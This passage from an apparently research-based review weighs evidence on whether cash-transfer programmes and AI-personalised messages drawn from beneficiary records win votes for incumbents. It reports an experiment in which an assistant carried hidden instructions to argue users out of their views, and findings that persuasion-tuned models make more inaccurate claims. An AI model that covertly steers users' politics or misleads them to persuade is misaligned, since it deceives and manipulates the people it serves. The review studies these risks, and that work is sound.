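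Two other studies support the reanalysis. An earlier study by Green used Progresa's poverty threshold as Manacorda and colleagues used Uruguay's, and also found no effect. Imai and colleagues' own very large randomised experiment on a second programme found no gain for the incumbent either. De La O's estimate is therefore weak evidence that cash transfers win votes.

The corrected result concerns whether receiving Progresa earlier won the PRI more votes, which is a narrower question than whether the programme helped the party at all. If families become grateful when the first payment arrives, six months would be long enough, and the early and late villages would vote alike even though the programme had helped the PRI in both. *Undermining Clientelism with Collective Confidence* (Phillips 2025) adds that people may also reward the government in places that only expect the programme to arrive.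 Comparing early and late villages would not reveal either effect.

Imai and colleagues also ask why voters would reward a party for spending over which it had no discretion and which its rivals had supported. This point may explain why the results in Uruguay and Mexico differed. PANES was the flagship programme of a new government whose predecessor had mostly expanded existing programmes. Mexico's Congress, where the PRI had lost its majority in 1997, approved Progresa's budget and its formula for choosing recipients. From 1998, everything the programme sent to families also carried a notice that their benefits didn't depend on their vote and that "no candidate is authorized to grant or withhold benefits under the program."

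### Mayors who claimed credit in the Philippines

Philippine mayors had no say in who received the national cash transfer known as 4Ps. The central government chose the families with a secret formula and paid the money into their bank accounts. Several mayors still claimed credit for it before the 2010 elections. Labonne (2012) reports in *The local electoral impacts of conditional cash transfers* that one told recipients the payments would stop if he lost. A programme employee who tried to correct this received death threats and had to move to another municipality. In 2012 the central government banned local officials from putting their names and photos on anything with the programme's logo.

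The threat was empty, but recipients had no easy way to know that. The compliance condition depends on how much of the benefit a voter thinks the mayor can stop, which may be far more than he can.

Labonne estimated the programme's effect on votes for incumbent mayors by using a lottery that the World Bank had run to evaluate the programme. In eight randomly chosen municipalities, only half the villages joined in 2009, while in eleven others all of them did. Labonne had May 2010 municipal election results for 17 of the 19, and counted a relative who ran in place of a term-limited mayor as the incumbent. In municipalities with competitive politics, the incumbent's share of the vote was 26 percentage points higher where all villages had the programme than where only half did. Labonne found no effect where one family had won at least five of the six previous elections.

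A 26-point effect is hard to believe if it came only from the families who got the money. About 69% of households were eligible, so extending the programme from half the villages to all of them reached roughly another 35% of households. About three quarters of these additional recipients would have had to vote for the mayor because of the programme. Labonne also found no difference within municipalities between villages that had the programme and villages that didn't.

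Labonne's explanation is that mayors spent their own budgets in the villages that had missed out, and so won votes there as well. The mayors' claims of credit could also have impressed people in every village. The gap could also be partly due to chance. About half the municipalities were each controlled by a single family, which leaves only nine or so in the competitive group, so one or two unusually popular mayors could account for much of the difference. Labonne used statistical tests designed for small numbers of municipalities, but these can't make the estimate precise.

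Labonne worried that central programmes might keep bad mayors in office. But Koyama, Labonne and Querubin's later study of the same programme, *Social Protection and Female Empowerment in Philippine Local Politics*, found that the transfers increased the number of candidates in village elections between 2002 and 2013, especially among women eligible for the payments. Village office ranks below the mayor's, so both findings could be true.

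### Whether a secure income weakens local patrons

A family with a guaranteed income should find it easier to turn down food from a local politician who wants its vote. Frey (2019) tested this in Brazil using an unrelated health policy. From August 2004, municipalities with fewer than 30,000 residents and a score below 0.7 on the Human Development Index could get 50% more federal money for family doctors. The doctors told poor patients about Bolsa Família, and more than a tenth of recipients in one survey said they had heard of it from them. Municipalities just inside the limits should therefore have enrolled more families in Bolsa Família than those just outside.

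According to Phillips's summary, Frey found that where enrolment rose, mayors standing for re-election lost support, elections became more competitive, and clientelist parties put up fewer candidates. The same programme may therefore help presidents, who get credit for it, and hurt mayors, because it makes voters less dependent on them.

A re-examination has since cast doubt on the first step of Frey's argument. Samiahulin (2026), in *Global Testing in Multivariate Regression Discontinuity Designs*, developed a test for cut-offs that depend on two numbers, here population and development. Estimates at individual points on such a boundary are unreliable because few municipalities lie close to any one point. Averaging over the whole boundary can hide effects, because a rise at one point can cancel a fall at another. Samiahulin first estimates whether the effect at each point is positive or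 negative, then reverses the sign of the negative effects so that they don't cancel the positive ones.

He applied the test to Frey's setting, using only 2008 data. The estimated jump in Bolsa Família coverage was 3.2 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.43, so an estimate at least this large would occur 43% of the time even if there were no jump. If the extra money for doctors didn't raise enrolment, differences in how these places voted can't be an effect of Bolsa Família.

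Only one of the eight political outcomes that Samiahulin tested, the share of spending that went to the poor, was statistically significant. It rose at some points on the boundary and fell at others. The results for mayors' votes, their margins of victory and the entry of clientelist challengers could easily be due to chance. Samiahulin writes below the table that all but one of the outcomes remained significant, but the table's p-values show that only one did.

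This doesn't refute Frey, because Samiahulin used a single year of data and notes that weighting population and development differently might make the test more sensitive. But Frey's result is no longer firm enough to support the argument without a different kind of evidence.

In 2017 Phillips surveyed 1,881 poor households in 27 municipalities in north-eastern Brazil, where vote buying is still common. Just over a fifth said someone had offered to buy their vote in the previous year's local elections. Bolsa Família had a limited budget, so at least two million eligible people nationwide were on a waiting list. Phillips compared recipients with people on the list who lived in the same municipality and had similar incomes, education and families.

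He asked them how they would respond to an offer to buy their vote. Of those on the waiting list, 79% said they would refuse, compared with an estimated 94% of recipients. Yet recipients were no more or less likely to have voted for the sitting mayor, and no more likely to support the Workers' Party for president. This may be because it is easier to refuse a hypothetical bribe in front of an interviewer than to vote against a mayor who controls the local clinic.

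The share of a municipality's residents on Bolsa Família made more difference. Where it was ten percentage points higher, the odds of voting for the mayor were about 65% lower among people outside the programme and 63% lower among recipients. A 65% drop in the odds would take a mayor from 50% of the vote to about 26%. The comparison covers only 27 municipalities and has no lottery or cut-off, so mayors in the places with most recipients may have been unpopular for other reasons.

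Phillips's explanation is that voters hold back from opposing a patron until they expect others to oppose him too. A voter who opposes a patron gains nothing if the patron wins anyway, and may lose access to his favours. Once enough neighbours have an income that he can't take away, he begins to look beatable, and even people outside the programme dare to vote against him. This fits the earlier calculation that threats work best when an incumbent seems certain to win.

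To test the idea, Phillips asked people to predict how an imaginary neighbour would vote. Where the programme was widespread, respondents were more likely to expect a recipient to reject a clientelist candidate, though the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.062). Where few people received the benefit, respondents expected recipients to be less willing than others to reject such a candidate.

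### The money and the message

The studies above compare people who differ in whether they receive a benefit, how long they have received it or how many of their neighbours receive it. They don't isolate the effect of AI-personalised messages, because an incumbent who uses AI with beneficiary records changes only what recipients are told about a benefit they would have received anyway. Measuring that effect would require comparing recipients who get the message with recipients who don't.

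| Study | Groups compared | What differed | What both groups could hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manacorda and colleagues | Households on either side of a cut-off | Cash and a food card | The government's national publicity |
| De La O | Early and late villages | 15 more months of payments | The election campaign and the notice about votes |
| Zucco | Municipalities with more or fewer recipients | The share of families paid | National news and campaigns |
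| Labonne | Municipalities with all or half of villages covered | Payments in more villages | Mayors' claims of credit |
| Phillips | Recipients and people on a waiting list | The monthly payment | Local and national campaigns |

Uruguay's government advertised PANES heavily, for example, but families on both sides of the threshold saw the advertisements. If the advertisements persuaded everyone equally, they raised support on both sides without changing the gap of 11 to 14 points. That gap therefore doesn't show how much support a party would gain by advertising more. Comparing Mexico's early and late villages also can't show whether the notice about votes protected anyone, because both groups received it.

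Evidence from Brazil comes closest to separating the effect of payments from the effect of publicity about them, because the first transfers attracted so little attention. Zucco reports that six news outlets published about 200 articles on the transfers around the 2002 election and more than 800 around the 2006 election. In 2002 the payments also came from several programmes with different names. Even so, the incumbent's candidate gained about as much per family receiving transfers in 2002 as in later years. In seven small municipalities where no families received transfers in 2002, the candidate did about 5 to 7 points worse than in similar places where the usual share of families did, though with so few municipalities this could be chance. The money therefore seems to have won votes with little publicity. Publicity may still matter, since press coverage is a poor measure of what recipients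 heard from officials or from each other.

Telling recipients who provides a benefit can win votes only from those who don't already know. By the 2010 election, 84% of Brazilians surveyed knew that Bolsa Família was a federal programme. Suppose the same was true of recipients, and that those who didn't know gave the president no credit. The 11-point effect among the poorest recipients would then come entirely from the 84% who knew, and average about 13 points among them. A letter that everyone read and believed would have the same 13-point effect on the remaining 16%, adding 2.1 points across all recipients. If a fifth of voters are recipients, the president would gain about 0.4 points nationally.

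That could still matter in a close election, and the gain would be larger where people are less sure who pays. The Philippine mayors could claim credit because voters expect mayors to bring in money from the capital, and a recipient can't tell from her bank balance whether her mayor did. An incumbent might gain most from benefits that recipients have never linked to any politician, such as an automatic tax reduction, or that several levels of government share.

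A message may also work in ways other than telling recipients who pays them. It could remind a supporter to vote, or warn a recipient that the other party would cut her payment. If Baumgartner is right that voters punish losses more reliably than they reward gains, the warning should be the more powerful appeal, but recipients have to believe it. In Brazil in 2010 it would have been harder to believe, because every major candidate had promised to keep the programme.

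If the AI system does something useful, the Uruguayan estimate is a better guide to its effect on votes than a study of advertising. A chatbot that gets a late housing grant paid gives the pensioner money she would otherwise have received months later or not at all, so she has a reason to be grateful even if the conversation never mentions the party. However, a grant that arrives two months sooner is worth far less than the Uruguayan payments, which increased a family's income by half.

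An experiment could isolate the effect of the message by keeping everyone's payments the same. Researchers would randomly assign pensioners to receive a neutral notice of their new pension, the same notice with the prime minister's name and a claim of credit, or a conversation with an AI system that has access to their file. If 50% of the first group and 52% of the second later supported the government, the claim of credit would have raised support among pensioners by two percentage points, regardless of how many votes the pension itself had won. Support in the third group would show what the conversation added.

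Phillips's results show that estimates of that support depend on which questions researchers ask. If he had asked only about vote-buying offers, Bolsa Família would have seemed to change recipients' politics a great deal, but his questions about actual candidates showed no difference. Both kinds of question relied on what people told an interviewer. Researchers can't see individual ballots, but they could assign messages by whole precincts and compare the official results, provided that they match the precincts correctly.

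## Experiments on how far AI conversations change political views

Experiments with AI chatbots measure the effect of a conversation without changing anyone's benefits, but most pay people to talk to the chatbot. A ruling party would first have to get voters to reply, and the evidence suggests this is harder than changing the views of those who do.

### AI compared with skilled human persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The experiments were preregistered, so their plans were published before any data was collected. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants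 did not know whether their partner was an AI or a person, and a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Apart from the random recruits, the human persuaders were skilled or experienced, and the best in each group won £1,000. The tournament winners were the top tenth of 1,154 people who competed at the same task. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, and the researchers paid them for about eight hours of preparation.

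| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems shifted views by about 13 points. For coaching, 43 debaters spent eight hours with a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's views and what the AI would have written at any point. In a direct comparison, they improved by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

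The AI's main advantage was how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, give or take about 1.7 points. Its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the average number of claims predicted the size of the shift very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell which claims were false. A pensioner might also miss a false claim about national health spending, but she would probably notice one about her own pension.

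This result matters for phone calls because reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, so AI calls of the kind Indian parties have made can't deliver information as fast as text. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test speech, but if their result carries over, an AI caller would be roughly as persuasive as a well-prepared debater. That would still be useful to a party, which could never hire enough debaters to call every pensioner.

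The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. The money was real, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is much easier than voting against one's usual party.

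In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. At this rate, a party that used AI to talk to pensioners ten months before an election would keep about a seventh of what it gained. A government could talk to them every month instead, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repetition would sustain the effect.

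### Views of candidates

People may change their minds about a policy more easily than about a party. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in which Lin and colleagues tested this with candidates. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. According to Nature Asia, the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them. They rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

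Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to an AI that supported her, and likely Harris voters moved 2.3 points towards Trump after talking to one that supported him. According to Science in Poland, these effects were about four times as large as those of television-style advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. About a third of the effect remained a month later. Conversations about policies worked better than conversations about the candidates' personalities, which would help a party that wants to talk about pensions.

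The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland, which both held national elections in 2025. Chatbots moved candidate ratings there by about ten points on average, Smithsonian Magazine reports. The samples were similar in size to the American one, with about 1,500 people in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Scientific American. In Massachusetts, about 500 people discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the shift was more than ten points.

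A likely reason for the weak American result is that most voters had already made up their minds about Trump, whereas few had a fixed opinion on psychedelic drugs. The countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't show that this is the reason. If it is, a long-serving incumbent, whom voters also know well, should expect results closer to the American ones.

A shift of four points on such a scale is also different from a gain of four percentage points in votes. If every Trump supporter moved from 20 to 24 out of 100 in favour of Harris, none of them would change their vote, but if many started at 48, the same shift could win Harris many votes. On policies, many people in the experiments did change sides. Among people who initially opposed the proposal in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to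 a person.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to it. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

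For 1,422 people, the assistant had hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions. It could do so only where the subject fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. Another 1,106 people used the ordinary assistant. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary assistant, then had one conversation at the end in which a chatbot openly tried to change their view of basic income.

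Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm opinions about it and because it can come up in any conversation about work or money. They paid participants $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, but after five weeks the assistant had mentioned basic income to only a third of the people it was supposed to persuade. The researchers then added an economic story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen a mention of basic income.

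The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary) in the intended direction. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When the researchers reduced a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month to yes or no, the covert persuasion shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero, and its 95% range on the yes-or-no question ran from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7.

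The 0.034 figure is an intent-to-treat effect, so it includes people who never saw the argument. The hidden instructions raised the share who saw it by 51 percentage points. Dividing the effect by that increase gives an estimate of 0.068 for people who saw the argument because of the instructions. The open conversation was still about five times as effective, so missed exposure explains roughly a factor of two in the tenfold difference, and the weakness of the covert argument explains the rest.

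The covert argument was weak partly because it was short. A typical covert conversation included about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. People whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, but their views changed no more than the others' did.

The timing of the measurements also favoured the open conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, while many people in the covert group had last seen an argument days or weeks earlier. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the covert effect was so small. If the open conversation's effect faded as quickly as those in Lin and colleagues' study, about 0.12 would have remained after a month, still more than three times the covert effect.

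Some users noticed the covert attempt. On five-point scales, the covert group rated the assistant about 0.12 points more biased and about 0.13 points more inclined to persuade than the control group did. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend, although they had used it about as much as the others during the study.

### How a call from the government differs

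The assistant in this experiment had to wait for people to raise a suitable subject, and people rarely raise politics with a chatbot. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic on use of its chatbot Claude in the last week of September 2026, shortly before the American midterm elections. Only about 0.5% of American conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about one in 10,000 the user asked for advice on how to vote. A government that calls a pensioner can start by talking about her pension, and it does not need to hide that it wants her support. In both respects the call is more like the open conversation, which moved opinion a great deal.

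Voters can refuse or end a conversation with an AI. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters and offered payment, but enrolled only 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical conversation, and acknowledge that it would be hard to get people to talk for that long outside a paid survey.

A government helpline falls between the two. A pensioner whose housing grant is late contacts it herself and has a good reason to stay until she gets an answer. The conversation is already about something the government provides, so the AI system would almost always have a chance to praise the ruling party. But if it added only a sentence or two of praise, the effect would probably be small, as it was with basic income. A longer argument might persuade more people, but it would be more obvious, and someone who wants to know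 where her money is may resent having to read it.

### From one conversation to a whole electorate

A message can change someone's mind only if she receives it and then accepts it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, argue that most research on AI persuasion measures only acceptance, because it guarantees that participants receive the message. To estimate the effect on everyone a party tries to contact, one can multiply three numbers:

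average effect = share reached × share of those reached who hold a conversation × effect per conversation.

Suppose the party reaches 40% of the people on its list, 5% of those hold a conversation, and the conversations have an average effect of 10 points. The average effect across the list is 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.2 points. On a list of 10 million people, the party would reach 4 million and talk to 200,000. If 10 points means ten extra votes for every hundred conversations, the party would gain 20,000 votes.

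Reply rates from real campaigns suggest that even this may be too high. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, used an AI assistant to text voters it had identified as undecided. It texted more than 1.1 million people and just over 10,000 replied, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). The example assumes that 2% of the whole list will talk. At 10 points per conversation, the texts would have won about 1,000 votes. Taylor won easily, so we can't tell from the result whether they helped.

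Figures from Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, are similar. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) quotes a partner at the company who said that 5–10% of people respond and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more texts. He also said that the company had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. If he counted every reply as a conversation, 2.5 million texts to different people should have produced at least 125,000. If he counted only exchanges of ten or more texts, his percentages imply 12,500 to 50,000, which is consistent with the number he gave. A reasonable guess is therefore that about 1% of texts lead to a long conversation. Someone who sends a single reply has probably not had the kind of conversation that the experiments measured.

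The next table shows the example with one or more of its three numbers changed. The alternative values are hypothetical, except for 3 points, which is roughly what Lin and colleagues found for American candidates.

| Case | Reached | Hold a conversation | Effect per conversation (points) | Average effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 5% | 10 | 0.20 |
| American candidates | 40% | 5% | 3 | 0.06 |
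| More accurate phone numbers | 90% | 5% | 10 | 0.45 |
| A better reason to reply | 40% | 20% | 10 | 0.80 |
| Both improvements | 90% | 20% | 10 | 1.80 |
| Both, but only brief political remarks | 90% | 20% | 2 | 0.36 |

The most direct effect of government contact lists would be to raise the share of people the party reaches, since pensioners have reason to keep their details accurate. The party already reaches 40% in the example, so this could increase the effect by at most two and a half times. The share who hold a conversation starts at only 5%, so it has far more room to grow. A phone number alone won't raise it much, but a record showing that a woman's housing grant is two months late might, because a message about the grant gives her a reason to reply. Whether facts from her file would also make the party's arguments more convincing is a separate question.

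The last row shows why these improvements may not multiply. People who reply because their grant is late want to discuss the grant. If the AI system can add only brief political remarks, the smaller effect per conversation may cancel out the gain from having more conversations.

Government lists could also make it cheaper to find people for chatbots to talk to. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. These figures are out of date because they come from models from 2024 and early 2025, which were only about as persuasive as campaign videos. They also concluded that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a chatbot.

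### What voters think of campaigns that use AI

The calculation so far assumes that people who ignore a message are unaffected by it, but they may think less of the party that sent it. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to name a political issue that mattered to them. Each person then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on the issue and wanted to talk. The description varied at random in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether they would talk to a human campaigner or an AI chatbot.

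Participants judged the campaign more harshly if it used AI. On seven-point scales, the use of AI lowered their rating of how acceptable the contact was by 0.58 points in the United States and 0.55 in Britain, and their opinion of the organisation behind it by 0.55 and 0.48 points. They also said they would be more likely to avoid campaigns in future. Openly trying to persuade people had a similar effect, and it was much more likely than the use of AI to make them feel that the campaign threatened their freedom to decide for themselves.

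Yet using AI did not measurably change whether people said they would take part. In Britain, those who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more open to a chatbot than to a human campaigner. AI may therefore damage a party's reputation without reducing the number of people who talk to it. Participants were reacting to a short description, however, and a pensioner who gets quick help with her grant might judge the chatbot more kindly. The campaign in the description also always disagreed with the participant, so a party that contacted its own supporters might damage its reputation less.

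North Dakota and California require campaigns to tell people in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant, Javaid reports. Such a notice may do little to make the chatbot less persuasive. When Chen and colleagues had the same chatbot introduce itself as a human to some participants and as an AI to others, it was equally persuasive. Perceived political bias seems to matter more. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT argue against people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it was less persuasive when people perceived it as politically biased. A chatbot that openly speaks for the ruling party would be seen as biased from the start, particularly by the opposition voters the party most needs to win over.

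Even a small loss of goodwill could cancel the gain, because far more people receive a message than reply to it. In the original example, 2% of the people on the list hold a conversation, which raises the party's average support by 0.2 points. Another 38% receive the message and ignore it. If the message lowers support among them by half a point, the party loses 0.19 points, nearly all of that gain. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch measured opinions of campaigns rather than votes, so the real loss could be larger or smaller. A party could reduce the risk by contacting only people likely to welcome the message, such as those whose grants are late, but it would need the government's files to identify them.

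## Experiments on what personal data adds to a message

A party can use a list of pensioners with late housing grants to decide whom to call, on which number and when. It can also give the AI system facts about each pensioner to use during the call. The main experiments on personal data test only whether such facts make a message more convincing, not whether the data helps a party reach people.

### The largest test of personalisation

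*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. These experiments came before the contests between AI and human persuaders. Each participant discussed a political issue by text with one of 19 AI models instructed to argue for a particular position. The 707 issues covered subjects such as housing, taxation and health care. The models ranged from small ones that can run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most advanced in May 2025. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. They could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges and nine minutes.

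The researchers tried three ways of using personal data:

1. They added the participant's initial rating, and her written explanation of it, to the AI's instructions.
2. They trained models on earlier conversations that had been persuasive. In about half of these, the model also saw the participant's rating, her explanation and nine further facts, including her age, education, party and trust in AI.
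3. They built a reward model, a second AI model that scores 12 or 20 possible replies and picks the one it predicts will persuade best. In half the conversations, the reward model could use the same personal facts.

Across all three methods, personal data added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, with a 95% range of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point in any of the experiments. Since the average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points, the data made the AI about 5% more persuasive. Most other changes that Hackenburg and colleagues tested made more difference:

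| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of open-source models | 2.3 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A reward model choosing the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
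| Personal data | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size but differed in their post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text. A reward model raised the effect of one small, free model from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A challenger without government files could therefore gain more from this method than an incumbent would from personal data like that in the experiments. The challenger would first need tens of thousands of conversations with measured results to train the reward model.

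Hackenburg and colleagues also compared eight sets of instructions. The AI was most persuasive when told to provide facts and evidence, 27% more so than when simply told to be as persuasive as it could. Under two other sets, the AI adapted to the listener, either by drawing out her views before arguing or by appealing to her moral values, and both were less persuasive than the simple instruction. Each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personal data added roughly as much as one and a half extra claims.

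The data may have helped the AI so little because the conversation supplied much of the same information. A pensioner who distrusts the government's housing policy, for example, will probably say so in her first reply, and an AI without her file can then use that too.

The most persuasive settings also produced more false claims. Overall, an AI fact-checker rated 81% of the claims accurate, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, its accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be most persuasive, opinion moved by 15.9 points and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

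The false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. Telling one model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Among conversations with the same number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive either. If this also holds for claims about benefits, an AI system that takes its facts from accurate records could be as persuasive as one that makes things up.

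A gain of 0.43 points would win few votes. In the earlier example, where 200,000 conversations won 20,000 votes, personal data would add about 860. The gain would also be far too small to lock in a policy in the extended version of Kunievsky's model. Because costs in that model rise with the square of the distance, an AI that is 5% more persuasive lowers them by only about 9%. The incumbent would need an AI nearly 50% more persuasive to bring its costs below 45% of its rival's.

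### Why earlier studies seemed to disagree

Some earlier studies found that tailoring a message made it more persuasive, and others didn't. The studies differed in what they compared the tailored message with, what data they used and what they counted as persuasion.

In 2022, Tappin and colleagues tested video ads for an American immigration bill and for universal basic income. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed ads to more than 23,000 people to learn which ad worked best on whom. About 5,000 other people then saw the best ad overall, a random ad, or the ad a statistical model predicted would work best on someone like them. Choosing the ad by a single trait, such as party, was up to 70% more effective than showing everyone the best ad. Using more traits, up to four, added nothing further, and the gain from targeting varied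 a good deal between the two policies.

These researchers chose among finished ads and had already measured how different people reacted to each one. An AI system that receives only a list of traits has to predict those reactions without the measurements. A campaign could run similar tests, but David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that campaigns rarely get reliable information on how people vote. Even where such tests are possible, the result suggests that detailed files may give an incumbent little advantage, because one trait was enough and a challenger can often find out one trait.

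In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested how well an AI can guess what will persuade someone from facts about them. They asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, such as age, religion, occupation and party. GPT-4 then wrote each person in the main groups a message of about 200 words. Some messages were generic, some used between one and nine of the person's real traits, and some used deliberately wrong traits. The table shows how many points each kind of message added to support for the position it argued for.

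| Issue | Generic | Correct traits | Wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.9 | 7.3 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 8.4 | 5.6 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 6.2 | 4.8 | 3.1 |

On NATO, the generic message was more persuasive than messages tailored to either correct or wrong traits, though tailoring looks very effective if one compares only the latter two. On average, the difference between generic and correctly tailored messages could be due to chance. Its p-value implies a 95% range from a loss of about 3.6 points with tailoring to a gain of about 0.8, which is compatible with the small gain in the later British experiments. Using more traits didn't help either. People aged 46 or over responded more strongly to the tailored messages than younger people did, which might interest a party that wants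 to reach pensioners, but older people may have responded more to any message.

The choice of comparison also helps explain a more positive result in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024). British participants rated how persuasive they found ten political ads and took a test of openness to experience, a personality trait that includes liking new things. They gave slightly higher ratings to ads whose style better suited their personality. This shows that a good match is better than a bad one, but not that it is better than a strong generic message. The effect was less than half as large for ads rewritten by ChatGPT as for the original ads.

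Simchon and colleagues also measured how persuasive people thought the ads were, not whether anyone's views changed. They calculate that a perfect match would persuade about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 than a typical mismatch, but they count someone as persuaded if her rating of the ad passes the middle of the scale. A pensioner can find a party's leaflet well written and still disagree with it. Simchon and colleagues cite a review that found a correlation of 0.41 between such ratings and people's attitudes or intentions, so the ratings are informative but far from equivalent to measuring those attitudes or intentions directly.

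*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) measured changes in opinion among 900 people who debated either a human or GPT-4 for ten minutes. In half the debates, the opponent knew six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent's side were 81.2% higher than when they debated a human who lacked them. When GPT-4 also lacked them, the odds were 21.9% higher than with that human, a difference that could be due to chance.

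The odds were about 49% higher when GPT-4 had the personal facts than when it didn't (1.812 divided by 1.219). The original article reported this difference as statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) corrects a calculation error and gives a p-value of 0.07, with a 95% range from a 3% fall in the odds to a 128% rise. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the personal facts helped, though a large effect remains possible.

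*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026), published the month after the correction, still cites the 81.2% figure as the gain over a persuader without personal data. That persuader was a human, so the figure also includes the difference between a human and an AI.

If the facts did help in these debates, the short format may be part of the reason. GPT-4 could write only one or two sentences in each stage, so it couldn't win by presenting a lot of evidence, as the AI in the British experiments did. Choosing the right argument matters more when there is room for only one. Personal data might therefore help more in a short text message than in a long conversation, though none of these experiments tested this by varying the length.

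*Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some positive results but little gain from tailoring over strong generic instructions in large studies. The large studies deserve more weight, because they compare tailored messages with good generic ones and measure changes in opinion.

### What beneficiary records might add to a conversation

All of these experiments used traits and opinions that participants had reported themselves. A government file contains different facts, such as when a pensioner was last paid, whether a form is missing or which benefits she could claim but hasn't. An AI system could learn her age by asking her, but not why her grant is late. If records make conversations more persuasive, it is probably because they contain things she doesn't know and wants to find out.

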